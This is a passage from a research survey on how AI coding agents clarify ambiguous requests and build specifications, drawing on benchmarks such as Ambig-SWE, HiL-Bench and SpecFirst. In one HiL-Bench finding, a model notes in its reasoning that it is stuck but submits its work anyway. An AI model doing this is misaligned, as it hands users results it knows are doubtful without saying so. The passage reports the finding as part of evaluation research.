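GPT-4's specification rejects two of the five altered outputs, and the corrected one rejects four. Neither rejects [3,2], which may be fine because the request doesn't mention order. Since several outputs can be right for one input, Lahiri measures completeness as the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, and doesn't require it to reject all of them. When a specification accepts an altered output, either the specification has a gap or the output is acceptable to the user. Only the user can say which, so the altered output is a good one to ask them about next.

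The score depends heavily on which alterations the system tries. If it only repeated elements or added foreign ones, GPT-4's specification would score 100%. Lahiri says the alterations should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems naturally make. The user's earlier answers can help, since every output the user rejected is an altered output known to be wrong. Soundness has a similar limit, because a specification that accepts a few approved outputs may still reject a correct one that nobody tried.

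A machine also can't simply run a statement about every possible x. Lahiri's earlier work uses symbolic methods to evaluate such statements on particular tests. These methods also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed. Symbolic methods don't always give an answer, as the unsettled checks in Verina show.

The check is less informative if the formalizer had the approved tests while writing the specification, because it could have written the specification to fit them. Withholding one or two tests would make the check more informative but give the formalizer less to work from.

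### Repairing a specification without asking

Some systems test and repair the specification without consulting the user. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called VeriSpecGen, which also writes Lean and works in five steps.

1. A language model splits the description into requirements that each state one property.
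2. For each requirement, it writes inputs that the precondition should accept or reject. A program written by a language model supplies the right outputs, and the model alters some of them to make wrong ones.
3. The formalizer writes a specification with a separate clause for each requirement where possible.
4. Lean tries to prove that the specification handles each test correctly. If Lean can't decide, a language model judges the test. When a test fails, the system looks up which requirement it belongs to and has the formalizer repair that clause.
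5. Once every test passes, a model writes new tests designed to break the specification, and any that succeed start another round of repair.

On Verina, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. The 27.6-point gain is far larger than the 6.3 points from asking questions and required no effort from the user, but it took up to 25 rounds of repair and 60 tests per problem. The formalizer in the question study had only one attempt, so Allaham and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the scores directly.

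VeriSpecGen's result helps explain why questions made so little difference on Verina. Opus 4.5 failed 41% of the tasks at first, and repair fixed about two-thirds of those failures without any new information from a user. The failures were probably mistakes in writing Lean, or specifications that Verina could not confirm, more often than misunderstandings of the task. Verina's descriptions tend to be detailed, so questions might help more on a benchmark of short, careless requests.

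Repair can also lower a model's score. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 29.3% without repair, 27.0% when it judged and revised its own specifications, and 20.9% when it received test results that didn't identify which requirement had failed. The full system raised its score to 50.3%.

The weakness for clarification is that VeriSpecGen treats the program's outputs as correct even when the user's request doesn't determine them. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a requirement about ties. In [1,2] each number appears once, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide which to return. If the user's request doesn't give a rule, the program will still return something, and VeriSpecGen will repair the specification until it agrees with that output. A clarification system could ask the user about that one test and leave the rest to automatic repair.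 Neither study tried this.

### Translating the formula back and forth

Another automatic check uses only translations. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English version without seeing the original. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies which of the three translations went wrong, and the system repairs that one and redoes those after it, up to three times.

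For the traffic rules, Claude Opus 4.6 produced equivalent formulas 44.7% of the time without repair and 85.3% with it. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.3% to 82.7%, or to 90.7% when Claude identified the faulty translation. These increases overstate how much the specifications improved, because the system returns the first formula, which changes only when the first translation is repaired. Repairing the translation back to English or the second formalization removes a false alarm but leaves the specification unchanged.

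Amrollahi and colleagues also had a smaller model compare the original rules with their back-translations. It labeled the two unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules whose formulas were equivalent, and for 29% of the rest. The smaller model is unreliable on legal text, so these percentages are rough. The difference suggests that agreement between the formulas is some evidence that the translation is faithful, but far from proof. If the first translation drops a condition, the back-translation will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first.

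Other tests of round trips have mixed results. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on measuring how faithful specifications are, describes a test of Clover, a system that writes a new description of a program from its formal annotations and asks GPT-4 whether it matches the original. Clover accepted all 60 correct examples but rejected only 40% to 70% of the incorrect ones, depending on the kind. In another study, on mathematical statements in Lean, a round trip scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a model that directly compared the statement with its formalization scored 0.85.

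A round trip is least useful when the request is ambiguous. Suppose the formalizer interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number. The back-translation will be "keep one copy of each number", which is clearer than the original request, so the second formalization will almost certainly agree with the first. The check passes even if the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely. The user could catch the mistake if the system showed them the back-translation.

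## Clarification when the task is larger than one function

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, to remove duplicate customers from its order system. "Duplicate" is as ambiguous here as it was for a list of integers, but the surrounding project changes what the agent can find out and when.

A system can infer some of the user's intent from the existing code. If the login page treats Ann@shop.com and ann@shop.com as one account, capital letters probably don't distinguish customers, and a question about them would waste the user's time. *WiseSpec* (2026) describes a system that follows dependencies through the code, collects the relevant pieces and sorts what it finds into a structured list of requirements.

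The agent can't settle the rest by writing 100 candidates and running them all, as TiCoder does for short functions, because each candidate would change several files and need a working copy of the database. The choices also depend on one another. If the user wants to merge duplicates, the agent has to ask which address to keep when two records disagree, but it doesn't need to ask if the user wants to delete the older record. The agent also discovers some gaps only after it starts work. For example, it finds that old orders point to the records it is about to delete only when it opens the orders table.

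### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured three abilities separately: noticing that a request leaves something out, asking a useful question, and using the answer. It started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had judged these issues clear enough to solve. GPT-4o shortened each issue, keeping its technical terms but cutting details such as error messages and code.

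Each agent then worked on the full issue, on the shortened issue alone, or on the shortened issue with a user to question. GPT-4o played the user. It could see the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing, and if the agent asked about anything else, it replied that it didn't have the information. The agents produced code changes rather than a specification, and a change counted as working if it passed the project's tests.

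To measure whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave each agent full and shortened issues at random and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They used a neutral prompt, which said that the agent could ask if something was unclear, and a strong prompt, which said that asking questions was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent asked.

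| Model | Neutral prompt, shortened issue | Neutral prompt, full issue | Strong prompt, shortened issue | Strong prompt, full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

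Only Sonnet 4 responded to the strong prompt by asking more about the shortened issues but not about the full ones. Llama asked almost regardless of the issue, and DeepSeek asked less when told that questions mattered. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the test was easier than real work in one respect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with ones that reviewers had marked as unclear in the original collection, and the real ones contained more error messages, code and file references, which presumably makes a gap harder to notice.

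For the other two abilities, the prompt required the models to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues when they had a user to question than when they did not, with relative gains of up to 74%, but none matched its own success rate on the full issues. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue rate, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%.

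To estimate how much an agent learned from its questions, the researchers converted the information it had before and after asking into two lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured how far apart they were. This measure counts any new information, whether or not it helps. Llama asked an average of 2.6 questions per issue, often vague ones such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned the least. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from 4.0 questions as Qwen did from 6.0, probably because Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, including about details that were in the code. DeepSeek's questions were also often too specific for a user to answer.

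Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that how a model uses information matters as much as how much it obtains. They cite Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, which learned almost the same amount but solved 39.6% and 26.8% of the issues, respectively. This gap seems to reflect programming ability more than use of the answers, because both models recovered a similar share of the performance they reached when given the full issue. Qwen is a better example because in some runs the user told it which file to change and it still searched the project for that file.

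### Finding every gap in a task

Ambig-SWE counts an agent as having noticed the problem if it asks a single question, but a large task may have several gaps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), measures how many of them an agent finds. It has 150 code changes and 150 database queries, and human annotators planted three to five gaps in each. One task is to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". In other tasks, two requirements contradict each other. The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or by searching the project.

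The agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`, though Llama 3.3 70B answers them instead of a person. The model compares each question with the list of planted gaps, supplies the missing detail if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues report recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. They combine the two in one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so an agent that asks about everything scores poorly. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%.

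In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Queries solved, nothing missing | Queries solved, had to ask | Gaps found in queries | Code changes solved, nothing missing | Code changes solved, had to ask | Gaps found in code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
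| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The steep fall is partly a result of the design. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so it can find most of them and still fail most of its tasks. If Opus 4.6 found each gap independently with probability 0.612, it would find all four gaps in a typical task 14% of the time (0.612⁴). Over three attempts, it would have about a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of them, close to the 39.3% it achieved.

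The low precision (54% for Opus 4.6 on queries and 26% on code changes) is harder to interpret, because the tool marks a sensible question as irrelevant if the annotators hadn't anticipated it, even when a person could give a helpful answer.

The GPT models usually acted on a wrong assumption without detecting that anything was missing. Claude often recognized the problem. In 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A rule that forces a question at that point might help Claude, but it would do little for a model that doesn't detect that something is missing.

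Training may help models clarify larger tasks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that missed or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Leaving the final reward aside, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a gap. The ratio of reward to penalty therefore sets how readily the model interrupts users, and a developer could lower it for users with less patience. The trained model found more gaps, asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on queries also improved results on code changes, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

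### Drawing up a specification before the code

The agents in both benchmarks go straight from questions to code. *Turning Intent into Specifications* (Wang, Han and colleagues) instead tests whether an agent can produce a document that records what the user wants. The paper calls this document an executable specification, but it is structured prose, so another agent could build from it but a machine could not check a program against it. Its nine sections cover matters such as core features, constraints and what is out of scope.

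SpecBench, a benchmark by Wang, Han and colleagues, has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users with different levels of experience and different priorities. In one project, a user wants a cloud storage platform and has to choose whether deleted files are erased permanently, kept in a trash folder for a while, or recoverable only by an administrator. Each project has 80 such questions for the simulated user to answer. The agent sees the request and the user's past conversations on other projects, asks a limited number of questions, and then predicts all 80 answers. The score leaves out questions on which the user has no preference.

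Wang, Han and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents. Gemini CLI tended to stop asking questions early, even though its instructions were to continue unless it was confident, and it then misjudged many preferences. Claude Code and Cursor CLI usually asked as many questions as the limit allowed, but the extra questions helped little and sometimes made the document worse.

Wang, Han and colleagues' own system, Buddy, tries to answer questions itself before asking the user. It breaks the project into separate choices with four options each, builds three simulated users from the real user's past conversations, and lets them vote. If they agree confidently, Buddy adopts their choice. Otherwise, it asks the user. This saves effort, but the simulated users are all built from the same conversations, so they can be wrong together, much like five formalizations from one model. They point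 out that somebody who wanted a minimal portfolio site may want a dashboard with many features for work. Buddy would be safer if it showed the user the choices it had made by vote.

Widely used tools already have ways to ask users what they want. Trinh and colleagues mention Claude Code's `AskUserQuestion` tool and interactive modes in Codex and Cursor. GitHub's Spec Kit and a similar tool, OpenSpec, have the agent prompt people for a specification before it writes code. But a tool that can ask may still ask too rarely or about the wrong things, as the SpecBench results for Claude Code and Cursor CLI suggest.

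*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measures what a written specification contributes, though without a user. Agents must rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The first agent spends its whole session testing the program, for example with empty inputs, bad inputs and unusual combinations of options, and records the results in a document with six headings, such as error patterns and edge cases. A second agent then writes the new program from this document, and can still run the original if something is unclear. In the comparison condition, a single agent explores and writes code in the same session.

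| Model | Hidden tests passed, one agent | Hidden tests passed, specification first | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |

All four gains are statistically significant. Chen and colleagues think extra computation doesn't explain them, because the single agent always stopped on its own, well before its limit. But it might have done better if told to keep going, which they didn't test.

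One of their examples shows how a single agent can lose track of what it has learned. While rebuilding a program called gomplate, GPT-5.5 listed all the groups of functions in its fourth turn, but never mentioned six of them again and left them out of the finished program. It failed 126 tests as a result. A written specification keeps such a list in view. A user's answer could be lost the same way in a long session, so a system should probably write down each answer instead of relying on the conversation.

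The specification in SpecFirst is also structured prose. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests. In 26%, the document described the right behaviour too loosely, for instance by specifying that bad input causes an error but not which error code. In another 52%, the document was correct and complete, but the second agent still got the code wrong. If the specification had been a set of tests, running them would have caught many of those errors immediately.

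The layout of the specification seems to matter less than having one. On 50 programs, GPT-5.4-mini passed 55.9% of tests with no specification, 60.7% with a free-text specification and 62.6% with one organized under the six headings. With OpenSpec's layout, which states requirements with words like "must" and adds concrete scenarios, it passed 61.7%. The OpenSpec result reflects only the layout, because the agent filled it in by running a program and nobody answered any questions.

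### A missing constraint in an optimization model

Companies use optimization models to plan production, deliveries and staffing. Such a model is a mathematical program, which consists of an objective to minimize or maximize and constraints that the plan has to meet. Because the model is formal and a solver can find the best plan for it, a gap in the request leads directly to a different plan. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory with 15,000 production hours and demand for 1,000 units. The hours are clearly an upper limit, but the request leaves open whether the factory has to meet the demand on time or may deliver late.

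To see the effect, suppose there are two months with these hours and this demand in each, and every unit takes 12 hours, so the factory can make up to 1,250 units a month. A unit costs $50 to make in the first month and $40 in the second. Late delivery costs $4 per unit per month. Let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of units made, and b₁ and b₂ the numbers still owed to customers at the end of each month. The model is

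minimize 50x₁ + 40x₂ + 4b₁ + 4b₂

with b₁ = 1000 − x₁, b₂ = b₁ + 1000 − x₂, both x₁ and x₂ at most 1,250, and no variable below zero. The remaining constraint depends on what the user says about late delivery.

| Rule | Added constraint | Made in month 1 | Made in month 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time | b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $90,000 |
| Late delivery allowed, nothing owed at the end | b₂ = 0 | 750 | 1,250 | $88,500 |
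| Late delivery allowed | None | 0 | 0 | $12,000 |

If the system asks whether late delivery is allowed, the user says yes, and the system asks nothing further, the best plan is to make nothing and pay the late fees. The user's answer was correct, but it raised a second question about the final deadline. A solver exploits any omission as far as the constraints allow, which is the same danger Dalrymple and colleagues describe for proxies under strong optimization.

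The first question can also be unnecessary. If the late fee were $12, postponing a unit would save $10 and cost $12, so the factory would deliver everything on time under either of the first two rules. Ge and colleagues treat a request as complete only when every plausible way of filling the gaps gives the same mathematical structure, so the system should still ask under their definition. A system could instead solve both versions first and ask only if the plans differ, though the question would matter again if the late fee fell.

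The OR-Clarify benchmark has 100 requests with 178 missing requirements. A language model plays the user and answers only what the agent asks. The experiment ends before the agent writes any mathematics, so it measures which requirements the agent asked about, not whether the final plan was right. All the agents in the table use DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Type of question | Method | Requests with every missing requirement found | Questions per request |
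|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plain prompt | 42.6% | 3.2 |
| Open | ORPilot's interview | 54.6% | 4.9 |
| Open | InterOPT | 49.2% | 4.8 |
| Three options | Plain prompt | 41.4% | 2.4 |
| Three options or a correction | Plain prompt | 47.4% | 2.4 |
| Three options or a correction | InterOPT | 63.8% | 10.0 |

InterOPT, the researchers' own method, keeps a running list of gaps. It looks for new ones each turn in the objective, the constraints, the time limits and a few other categories, and writes three possible questions about gaps still open. It then asks the best one or declares itself ready. It found every requirement in about 16 more requests out of 100 than the plain prompt in the same format, but asked about 770 more questions, or about 47 for each additional complete request.

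Letting the user reject all three options is a much easier improvement. In 132 of 1,129 answers, about one in nine, none of the options was right, and the simulated user wrote a correction. Otherwise, it would have had to choose the closest wrong option, which the agent would have treated as fact.

With open questions, InterOPT's main problem was ending clarification too early, which it did in 40.6% of its runs. Its list of gaps didn't prevent this, because the list doesn't control the decision to stop and may be incomplete.

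### Asking at the start or as gaps appear

The strongest reason to ask early is that the user may not be available later. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 100 real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and required the agent to ask all its questions before writing any code. They argue that clients can't keep answering questions throughout a long project. A late question can also mean redoing work. In another SpecFirst example, a single agent gave one function the wrong signature, then rewrote the surrounding code five times without correcting the signature.

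By contrast, in a small experiment by Trinh and colleagues, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database and run queries, but 11% when it had only the text of the request. Contradictions were the easiest to find from the text alone, because it often contained both conflicting statements. The researchers designed the benchmark so that most gaps would appear only during the work, so the 11% figure is probably lower than it would be for ordinary requests.

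That experiment removed every way to inspect the project, so it shows the disadvantage of asking before reading anything. An agent can instead read first, then ask before it writes. Li, Wang and colleagues let their agents inspect the supplied files between questions. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes a system for building operating systems that re-examines the code after every answer, since each answer may expose new dependencies. The agent and the developer continue until they agree on what the change should do, and then another agent implements it. Sonnet 4 usually explores before asking, which is some evidence for this order, although it differs from Qwen in many other ways.

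In the SWE-Clar conversations where real clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking questions early, but nearly a third of the requirements came later. The timestamps don't show why. Some clients may have already known these requirements and would have stated them if asked, while others may have decided on them only after seeing part of the product. According to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), people who use specification tools keep developing their intent as the software takes shape. If so, opening questions can't uncover every requirement, however well the agent asks them.

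Early questions also can't guarantee a correct result. After talking to a simulated client, GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models on SWE-Clar, scored 87.5% on questions about the requirements, but only 67% of its finished programs passed all their tests.

For most projects, it probably makes sense for the agent to read the code, ask about anything the code leaves open, and then start writing, with permission to stop and ask again. The shop's agent could find the link between customers and old orders by reading the database, and ask about it before changing anything. But if it later found two records with the same email address and different dates of birth, it would have to stop and ask again, because the shop may never have considered whether two people can share an account.
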